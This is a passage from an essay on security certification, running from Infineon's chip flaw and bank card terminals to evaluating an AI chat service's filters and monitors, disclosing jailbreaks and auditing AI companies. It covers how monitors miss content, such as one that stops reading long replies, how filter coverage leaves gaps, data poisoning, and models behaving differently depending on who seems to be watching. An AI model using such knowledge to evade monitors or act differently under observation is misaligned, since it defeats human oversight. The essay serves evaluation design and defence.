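Roche reported the flaw to Infineon, its affected customers and the German and French certifiers in April 2024. By late July, Infineon had a working patch, which makes the random multiplier as long as the numbers it hides. Infineon offered Roche a patched chip to test, but Roche declined because confirming the repair would be hard without the source code, and left the job to the certification laboratories. This counts in favour of informed evaluation, because access to the code makes checking much easier once someone knows where to look.

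Most chips already in use can't receive the patch. Yubico had been preparing to replace Infineon's software with its own, and did so for new YubiKeys in May 2024. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports that Yubico planned no update for older keys and would decide on replacements case by case.

According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, the BSI issued three new certificates for TPMs with patched software and was still analysing other products. The BSI had already announced that German identity cards were not vulnerable. In November 2024, it recertified the M7892 B11 (BSI, 2024). That certificate covers a new version of the cryptographic software but still lists the older ones, so a buyer has to check which version a product contains and under what conditions the certificate covers it.

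### Two card terminals that passed

A product can also fail when most of its protections work as intended. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, two terminals that British shops used to read bank cards and PINs. They bought the terminals online for under $20 each. Both models had passed Visa's security evaluation.

The terminals protected the banks' cryptographic keys fairly well. The Ingenico had a switch that detected anyone opening the case and a fine mesh that detected drilling. But the PIN and card details passed between card and terminal unencrypted, along a single data line. The researchers reached that line on the Ingenico with a bent paperclip through a compartment for optional add-on cards, and on the Dione with a needle through a 0.8 mm hole. A criminal could use the data to make a magnetic-stripe copy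 of the card and withdraw cash. Neither terminal met any of Visa's four alternative criteria for passing, one of which was that planting a PIN-stealing bug should take more than ten hours.

Several organisations each made a choice that seemed tolerable on its own. The banks saved perhaps $1 a card by issuing cards that couldn't encrypt a PIN. The chip held a copy of the magnetic stripe's data, and some cash machines still accepted the stripe. A terminal designer who wanted to see how these choices fitted together faced 3,662 pages of specifications and test documents, plus rules that individual banks kept confidential. An industry insider told the researchers that designers had no guidance on how their module fitted into the whole.

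APACS, the British banks' trade association, denied that the evaluations were defective and refused to withdraw the terminals. It argued that tampering was harder than the researchers described and that criminals had simpler methods. GCHQ, the British certification body, replied that the Ingenico terminal had only been "evaluated" under the Common Criteria and never certified, so no certification body had overseen the work. APACS kept the report and the laboratory's name secret.

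This weakens the study as evidence about the Common Criteria, which Drimer and colleagues criticise heavily. It also means outsiders don't know what the evaluators had read. The terminals are better evidence about scope and incentives than about the effect of knowing the design.

### Tests that follow the developer's documents

An evaluator who takes the list of threats from the developer's documents will mostly test for dangers the developer has already considered. Infineon's engineers disguised k because they knew the inversion was sensitive. A document describing that protection might have reassured a reader who would otherwise have wondered about the timings.

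Specialists outside the company had similar beliefs. Roche quotes a 2020 paper noting that LibreSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, relied on the same algorithm, which was considered a hardened method, and that nobody had published an attack on it. Because the whole field shared this assumption, reading more documents wouldn't have corrected it.

One sign of this problem is a test plan in which nearly every test traces back to a sentence the developer wrote. If 38 of the chat laboratory's 40 tests check a described defence and only two began with something odd the team noticed, the plan probably misses the same flaws the developer missed. Another sign is a log in which the team closes unexplained observations by citing the documents.

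There is little direct experimental evidence that briefing testers narrows their search. Neither the Infineon case nor the terminal study compares briefed and unbriefed testers. The RedHerring experiment comes closer. Its warning about traps made an AI agent less productive even in code without decoys, but such a warning is very different from a design document. Evaluators should treat the narrowing effect as a plausible risk of unknown size.

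### Documents that differ from the product

Design documents can also describe a system that differs from the one in use. The configuration faults that the UK's AI Security Institute found in OpenAI's products may be examples, though neither case above clearly shows this.

Any difference in behaviour between the laboratory's copy and an ordinary one is a sign that the evaluation might miss a flaw. Roche bought two new YubiKeys after Yubico changed its software and confirmed from their signals that the new version didn't have the flaw. The chat laboratory can make a similar check by opening an account under another name and sending the same 200 messages to the live service and the test copy. If the two would treat 2% of such messages differently, the laboratory has a 98% chance of seeing at least one difference.

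### A scope that leaves out the weak part

For each secret or harmful output, an evaluator can list every route it might take and mark the ones that no test covers. Drimer and colleagues recommend a similar exercise, based on a short document that lists what each boundary in the system must protect and which assumptions about the other boundaries it relies on. The list for the chat service might look like this.

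| Route to the model | Input filter | Output monitor | In the test plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed message | On | On | Yes |
| Uploaded document | Off | On | No |
| Voice message | On, after transcription | On | No |
| Another company's app | On | Off | No |

A laboratory that tested only typed messages could accurately report a pass even though two of the other routes had no filter or no monitor. The developer may have good reasons to leave a route out of the evaluation, but the certificate then has to exclude that route too.

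In its 2020 report, the BSI states that the vulnerability results don't include a rating for cryptographic algorithms suitable for encryption and decryption. This exclusion probably doesn't explain why the evaluation missed Infineon's flaw, which was in signing. But a customer who needed the chip for encryption would have had to read the report closely to notice the exclusion.

### Too little time

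The Joint Interpretation Library suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip, after the evaluators have finished their vulnerability analysis. For a product built on an already certified chip, it suggests one to three. Laboratories may depart from these figures if they give reasons.

Three person-months is roughly 480 hours. The same guidance describes nine groups of attack methods, so an even split would allow about 53 hours for each. The 53 hours for the side-channel group, which includes working out secrets from how long operations take, would have to cover every cryptographic function on the chip. Roche had no such limit and could return to the problem after giving up.

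Charnock and colleagues report a time of under a week for outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is calendar time, so a large team might have put in more hours than it suggests. But extra people can't do much to speed up work that has to happen in sequence, such as designing a new test, running it and fixing what went wrong.

If a team is still finding flaws at a steady rate when it stops, it has probably run out of time. Suppose the chat laboratory finds 18 flaws in four weeks. Weekly counts of 5, 4, 4 and 5 suggest that many more remain. Counts of 11, 5, 2 and 0 are more reassuring, although the team may have run out of ideas.

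### Laboratories that the developer chooses and pays

In a 2008 study, Drimer and colleagues argue that a manufacturer will pick the laboratory that charges least and tests the product most leniently. Public agencies license laboratories partly to prevent this, but according to the study they appeared never to have withdrawn a licence, for fear of undermining confidence in the system. The economic argument is convincing, but the study doesn't compare laboratories chosen by manufacturers with those chosen by someone else.

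The Infineon certificates don't settle the question either. Infineon sponsored the evaluations in both 2020 and 2024, and the same German laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, carried them out. BSI's *EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026), a certificate for another chip family on Roche's list, also names that laboratory. A long relationship doesn't prove leniency, because a team that knows a design can test it faster, but that team may also carry an old assumption into every new evaluation.

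A certification body can ask whether the developer changed laboratories after a bad result, how much of the laboratory's income comes from that developer, and when the laboratory last failed a product.

### A second team that knows nothing

One remedy is to have a second team attack the system without a briefing or access to the first team's results. The overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose the briefed team finds 12 flaws and the unbriefed team finds 6, of which 4 are the same. The unbriefed team has found a third of the flaws the briefed team found. If it also found a third of all the flaws, there are 18 in total. The two teams found 14 between them, so about 4 remain.

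This calculation assumes that each team is just as likely to find a flaw the other team missed as one the other team found. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A flaw like Infineon's, which neither team would be likely to find, barely affects the estimate.

The main drawback is that this check takes time from the first team's attacks. In the chat example, a second team working 120 hours would leave the first with 160 of its 280 hours. A short uninformed test would also probably have missed Infineon's flaw, given how long Roche took to find it.

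Roche's method suggests a better use of those hours. With the Feitian card, Roche had a great deal of control over the chip but none of the developer's explanations. The chat laboratory could likewise give its second team the filter's live scores and an account exempt from bans, but no design documents. That team could test quickly without first learning why the developer believes the defences work.

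### Planting flaws to measure detection

A laboratory can measure how much its team misses by having someone else add known flaws to a test copy of the system. Suppose an engineer who has no contact with the team plants ten small errors in the chat service, such as a ban counter that resets too early or a monitor that skips part of a reply. If the team finds eight of them, its detection rate is probably about 80%. If it also finds 12 real flaws, the estimated total is 12 / 0.8 = 15, so about three real flaws remain undetected.

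With a sample of only ten, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Even finding all ten would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is at least about 74%. To show that it is at least 90%, the team would have to find 29 out of 29.

A larger sample doesn't help with flaws of a different kind. Suppose the service really has 14 flaws like the planted ones and 8 unlike them, and the team finds 80% of the first kind but only 10% of the second. On average it finds 11.2 + 0.8 = 12, as before, but 10 flaws remain instead of 3. The engineer can plant only the kinds of flaw that somebody has thought of. Someone who believed Infineon's inversion method was safe would have had no reason to plant a flaw there.

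Planting flaws also takes time. If each flaw takes four hours to build and six to find and write up, the developer spends 40 hours building ten, and the team spends 48 of its 280 hours on the eight it finds. The engineer has to make the flaws look natural, since testers may spot a recent edit more easily than an old mistake. Afterwards, the developer must confirm that none of the planted flaws has reached the live service.

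### Choosing the laboratory and paying outsiders

The certification body could choose the laboratory itself and pay it from a fund that developers finance. This would remove the developer's power to reward an easy test. But a new laboratory has to learn the product, which could take weeks, and few laboratories may have the right skills or equipment. Changing laboratories at every second certification would be cheaper and still bring in people with different assumptions.

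Drimer and colleagues would rather have the people who rely on a product evaluate it or, where that isn't practical, a hostile laboratory. Academics sometimes act as that laboratory, but far too rarely. More than 200 types of card terminal had been on sale in Europe before Drimer and colleagues published the first open evaluation of any of them. Merchants feared retribution from their banks, so the researchers could work with them only by protecting their identities.

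They therefore propose public bounties for equipment that people have to use. Anyone who found a vulnerability and disclosed it responsibly would receive $10,000 if the product had passed at EAL3, or $100,000 at EAL4. The certification body would pay, so a careless laboratory would cost its regulator money. The $100,000 reward would have paid for Roche's equipment several times over, but perhaps not for two years of intermittent work with no certainty of success.

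If the certification body pays the rewards and also judges the reports, it has a reason to reject valid ones, so someone else should decide which reports qualify. The rules also need to suit the product. The chat service's filter may miss thousands of phrasings, and a large reward for each would soon bankrupt the developer. The developer could instead pay only for attacks that break the written claim.

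An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of safety unless the developer knows how many people tried and for how long. The developer could ask participants to register and log their hours, and pay a small fee for well-documented failed attempts.

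## Reporting the result and keeping the certificate valid

By the end of a thorough evaluation, the chat laboratory has the filter's rules and threshold, accounts that nobody bans, and a file of messages that get malicious code out of the service. That file didn't exist before the evaluation. A thief who copies it before the developer has fixed the weaknesses can skip the hard work of finding an attack. A careless laboratory can therefore leave the service less safe than if nobody had tested it.

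### Guarding what the laboratory holds

Giving outsiders access has led to leaks before. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone then published all of it on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite this case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They consulted 39 experts, including people from AI developers and evaluators, with support from Google.

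Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access adds to each kind of risk. Overall, they consider permission to alter a model the riskiest access to grant, and access to an evaluation's data and results among the least risky. But they rate the risk of accidentally exposing those results as high. For a certificate about defences, this rating matters more than the overall one, because the results show which defences fail and how. The ratings are expert judgements rather than counts of incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

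Most of the controls they recommend are routine in computer security. The chat laboratory might apply them as follows.

| What the laboratory uses | Control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Design documents | Testers read them in a room on the developer's premises | Testers remember what they read |
| The filter | Testers use it remotely and can't export a copy | Someone trains an imitation on a long record of scores |
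| Accounts exempt from bans | The logins expire on the last day of testing | Someone steals a login before then |
| Working attacks | The laboratory encrypts them, and the contract sets a date for destroying them | Someone steals them before the retest is over |

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) prefer evaluating general-purpose AI (GPAI) on the developer's premises but consider this unfeasible for now. A secure room is good for reading documents but awkward for running attacks, since the laboratory would have to bring in its own software and keep its people there for weeks.

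Tlaie and Farrell describe a form of remote access in which evaluators can run any process on a system without copying its parameters, the numbers that training produced. The chat laboratory could write a program that searches the filter's internals for blind spots, run it on the developer's computers, and receive only the phrasings it found. The filter would stay with the developer, but the laboratory would now hold phrasings that an attacker could use at once.

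Need-to-know rules reduce the number of people who could leak a secret. For the secret that only two employees know, with the same 1% yearly risk of a leak from each person, briefing two people at the laboratory instead of five raises the chance that it stays secret for three years from 81% to 89%.

Hurel and colleagues assign every control either to the developer or jointly to the developer and the evaluator, but only the evaluator can control how its staff store attacks on their own machines. They partly cover this gap by recommending a mandatory security assessment of evaluators before they get access. The certification body would be a good choice to do this assessment, because a developer in a hurry might be tempted to approve an evaluator without checking properly.

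Their list doesn't directly cover an evaluator with several clients. Suppose the laboratory learns from the chat developer that a monitor stops reading after two thousand words, and then tests a rival's service. A tester who tries very long replies there may find the same flaw, which is good for the rival's users but reveals something about the first client. Using separate teams would prevent this but make the second test worse.

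If both companies bought the monitor from the same supplier, strict separation would also leave the rival exposed to a flaw the laboratory already knew about. Under Swire's model, this is a case for sharing information. The contract could let the laboratory warn other affected developers about the type of attack without naming the first client or passing on its documents.

### Tests that the developer shouldn't see

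Secrets can also leak from the laboratory to the developer. The chat developer's claim refers to an agreed set of 50 tasks, so the developer knows them and could train the filter on them. Suppose the filter then blocks 98% of attacks on those tasks, but only 70% of attacks on 50 new tasks of similar difficulty. The first figure would be poor evidence of how the filter treats other requests for malicious code.

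The two sides could instead agree on a large pool of tasks and a rule for drawing from it. Once the developer has frozen the service, the laboratory draws 50 tasks at random. The laboratory can also put its prepared attacks in a file and give the developer the file's digest beforehand. A digest is a short code calculated from a file, and practically no other file would produce the same one. The developer can't reconstruct the attacks from the digest, but can use it to check afterwards that the laboratory didn't change them.

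The developer can still see the attacks during the test, because every message passes through its computers. A contract can forbid the developer from training on those messages, and sending them from unidentified accounts makes them harder to pick out. Another option is a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. The developer loads the filter, the laboratory loads its tests, and only the agreed results come out. Tlaie and Farrell include enclaves among their safeguards, which are meant to protect evaluators as well as the developer's data.

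An enclave that returns only a final score is too restrictive for adaptive testing, because the team needs to see why each attack failed. The laboratory can run automated attack software inside the enclave, but human testers have to see at least some of the system's replies.

The developer also needs the successful attacks to fix the weaknesses, but once it has them, blocking them proves very little. The laboratory could hand over half of them and keep the rest for the retest, alongside new ones. If the repaired service stops every attack the developer was given but few of those withheld, the developer has probably patched the examples rather than the underlying weaknesses. The laboratory would then have to hand over the rest, because leaving the developer unaware of a known weakness would endanger users.

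Secret tests make it harder for a developer to contest an unfair fail. The certification body can deal with this by reading both the tests and the developer's objections.

### What to publish

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells assessments of this kind. She writes that customers need to know who did the work, whether they had the right expertise, which defences they examined and what they left out (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She also thinks a favourable report deserves scrutiny if the firm that wrote it helped design the defences. Her company would benefit from stricter rules about who may do this work, but a reader would need this information anyway.

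Readers of an informed evaluation also need to know what the testers were told and what was missing from the system they tested. The chat laboratory could split its findings between a public report and a confidential one.

| Question | Public report | Confidential report |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested, and who paid? | The laboratory, its relevant experience and its other business with the developer | Which tester learned which secret |
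| For how long? | 480 hours, including 200 reading code and 280 attacking | Daily logs |
| What did they know? | The filter's rules, threshold and live scores, but no passwords | The rules, threshold and scores themselves |
| What did they switch off? | Account bans during the search, but nothing in the final test | Settings and account names |
| What broke? | The service produced working code for 3 of 50 tasks; the attack took 140 hours to find and 5 minutes to repeat | The messages and replies |
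| What did the developer fix, and who retested it? | A redesigned monitor; after 80 hours of new attacks by the laboratory, 1 of 50 tasks still failed | The new attacks, and details of the remaining weakness |

The public column would let a reader check the result against the developer's claim, which allows one failed task. It would help an attacker very little. For example, an attacker who learns that the testers knew the threshold still doesn't know its value.

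Even a short description can tell attackers all they need to know. "The monitor missed forbidden material late in long replies" does so, and the laboratory should leave it out until the developer has fixed the monitor. After the fix, publishing it helps customers judge the repair and alerts other companies to check their own monitors. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose a similar rule for confidentiality agreements. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay.

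In product certification, the laboratory already sends its full technical report to the certification body, while the public sees the certificate and a shorter report. The BSI's public report on Infineon's chip showed readers what the vulnerability rating excluded. The evaluation of the Ingenico card terminal was secret, so outsiders had to take the British banks' word that it was sound.

A confidential report is much easier to trust if someone with no stake in the result has read all of it. Voluntary tests of AI models may have no such reader. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and giving them the right to publish what they find. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information,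 but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company reserving this right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, since a report containing working attacks needs some redaction. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, made a better objection, which is that redactions will be a political and commercial question. A developer could call almost any embarrassing detail proprietary. If a certification body approved each redaction and the public report included the reason, readers would at least know that the body had checked whether the missing text changed the conclusion.

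### Published defences in training data

AI developers train models on public text, so a published account of a defence may end up in a later model's training data. An attacker could then ask the model how to get past the defence, although the attacker could usually read the account directly. Publication would matter more if the defence monitored the model's own behaviour and the model learned from the account how to avoid it.

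Evidence supports parts of this process. Hurel and colleagues cite research that partly reconstructed the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, so models can retain some of their training text. In data poisoning, someone plants text in training data to change a model's behaviour. AISI reports that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests this may be easier than researchers had believed.

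Models can also answer differently depending on who they seem to be talking to. Krywko describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, which varied the apparent speaker while keeping the tasks the same. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the speaker seemed to be an employee of an AI company, though the effects were small on average.

None of these findings shows that a model has read about a monitor in its training data and used that knowledge to evade it. The poisoning research concerns text planted on purpose, and Transluce gave its models the relevant information during the conversation. A developer could test this directly by training two copies of a small model, adding documents about the monitor to only one copy's data, and comparing how often each evades the monitor.

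Until there is better evidence, withholding exact rules and thresholds from public reports is a precaution with little downside. The developer can also exclude its own security documents from its training data, but it can't make other companies exclude those documents from theirs. The public column of the table above contains little that a model could use, so this risk is a poor reason for publishing nothing.

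### Hearing about flaws after the certificate

Once the service is in use, many more people will attack it than the laboratory could employ to test it. Software companies have long relied on coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and may publish it after the company has had a limited time to fix it. On 2 September 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) proposed adapting this practice to AI defences. Their *From bugs to bypasses* explores how far cybersecurity methods can help.

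Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, names the two kinds of programme they suggest: "safeguard bypass bounty programmes" and "safeguard bypass disclosure programmes". In ordinary software security, a disclosure programme may offer only a way to submit reports, without payment. The agencies' main principles, as summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, are that developers should:

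- define what counts as a successful bypass
- review their defences and deal with the weaknesses they find before inviting outsiders
- make reports easy to track and reproduce

The agencies also warn that sorting reports may take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. A developer without mature security processes might mishandle the reports it receives.

Some open questions are already hard in software security, and AI makes them harder. One is how to rate the severity of a weakness without knowing where people will use the model. A bypass that produces malicious code matters little in a model that only sorts a shop's emails, but a great deal in a chat service. Another is how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models. If the first company to hear about it fixes its own model and publishes the details, it exposes the others.

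Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI business either excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or had no such programme. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceX's AI business about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

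For jailbreaks involving biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, both OpenAI and Anthropic required researchers to join a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic also barred them from discussing even resolved jailbreaks without consent. Under Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure from the US government rather than to the severity of the risks.

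They propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company and publish statistics after a delay. CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, has done similar work for software since 1988. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and might gain work from such a system, but the case for it doesn't depend on who does the testing. A developer that grades reports about its own defences has a reason to rate them minor, and an even stronger one if it holds a certificate that it could lose over a serious report.

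### When the certificate should lapse

A certificate for a service that changes every week can quickly go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend stating the assumptions behind each finding and automatically treating the finding as out of date when an important assumption fails.

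The chat developer's written claim already contains most of the assumptions needed to do this.

| Event | Effect on the claim | What the certification body does |
|---|---|---|
| The filter's rules leak | None, since the claim assumes the attacker knows them | Keeps the certificate valid |
| A copy of the filter leaks | The attacker can rehearse offline, which the claim rules out | Suspends it until the developer replaces the filter and the laboratory tests the new one |
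| Someone publishes a new kind of jailbreak | The laboratory may never have tried it | Has the laboratory try it within days, and suspends the certificate if the claim fails |
| The price of an account falls from $25 to 50 cents | The attacker's $500 now buys 1,000 accounts instead of 20 | Has the laboratory recalculate the protection from bans |
| The developer stops using the monitor | The laboratory tested a different system | Suspends it at once |

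The first two rows show why "a document leaked" is too vague as an expiry condition. A leak matters only if attackers now know or have something that the claim assumed they didn't. For a smartcard, the equivalent check is to recalculate the score with the leaked document counted as public.

Routine retraining needs a different rule, because suspending the certificate every week would make it useless. The certificate could cover future versions of the filter as long as the developer retrains it by an agreed procedure, reruns the laboratory's saved attacks each time, and reports any that work again. Rerunning saved attacks is only a static test, so the laboratory should also spend perhaps 40 hours every three months designing new ones.

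The certificate also needs a fixed end date, since nobody will notice every leak or new attack. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that something invalidates the result without anyone finding out. The chance that the result still holds is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, after four months and 0.95¹², or about 54%, after a year. A certification body that wanted to keep that chance at 80% or higher would need a new evaluation every four months.

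Customers have to be able to see when a certificate lapses. The certification body should keep a public page showing each certificate's current status and the versions it covers, because a developer has little reason to take a badge off its own website quickly.

### Auditors for AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose making these practices part of regular audits of whole AI companies, covering their security and decision-making as well as their models. They define four assurance levels, which are separate from Charnock and colleagues' three levels of access. Auditors rely more on information from the company at the lower levels, while at the highest they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything significant.

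They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all leading AI systems. The most advanced developers should soon reach the second, which gives auditors more access to non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the two highest levels.

They ask for whatever access the scope and level of the audit require, which may include a model's internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. The company might show particularly sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on its own premises.

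The proposal calls for reports with a standard structure that gives the scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Outsiders could receive a redacted version, while the board, executives and sometimes regulators would see the full report. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test AI models and could benefit from wider auditing. The proposal is voluntary unless governments or customers adopt it.

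Six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed up to a separate commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), an independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether a company's internal controls work. An independent committee of the company's board receives the auditor's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems. The accord creates no new legal requirements.

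In December, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month (White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five dated commitments. None specifies what the auditor may see, calls for a public report or sets a date for finishing the audit. Desai adds that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

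The companies will aim for their board committees to review compliance by 31 January as well. A company that hires its auditor on 31 December would give the auditor about 20 working days before that review. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most single evaluations of a model, and an auditor new to the company would also have to learn how its controls work.
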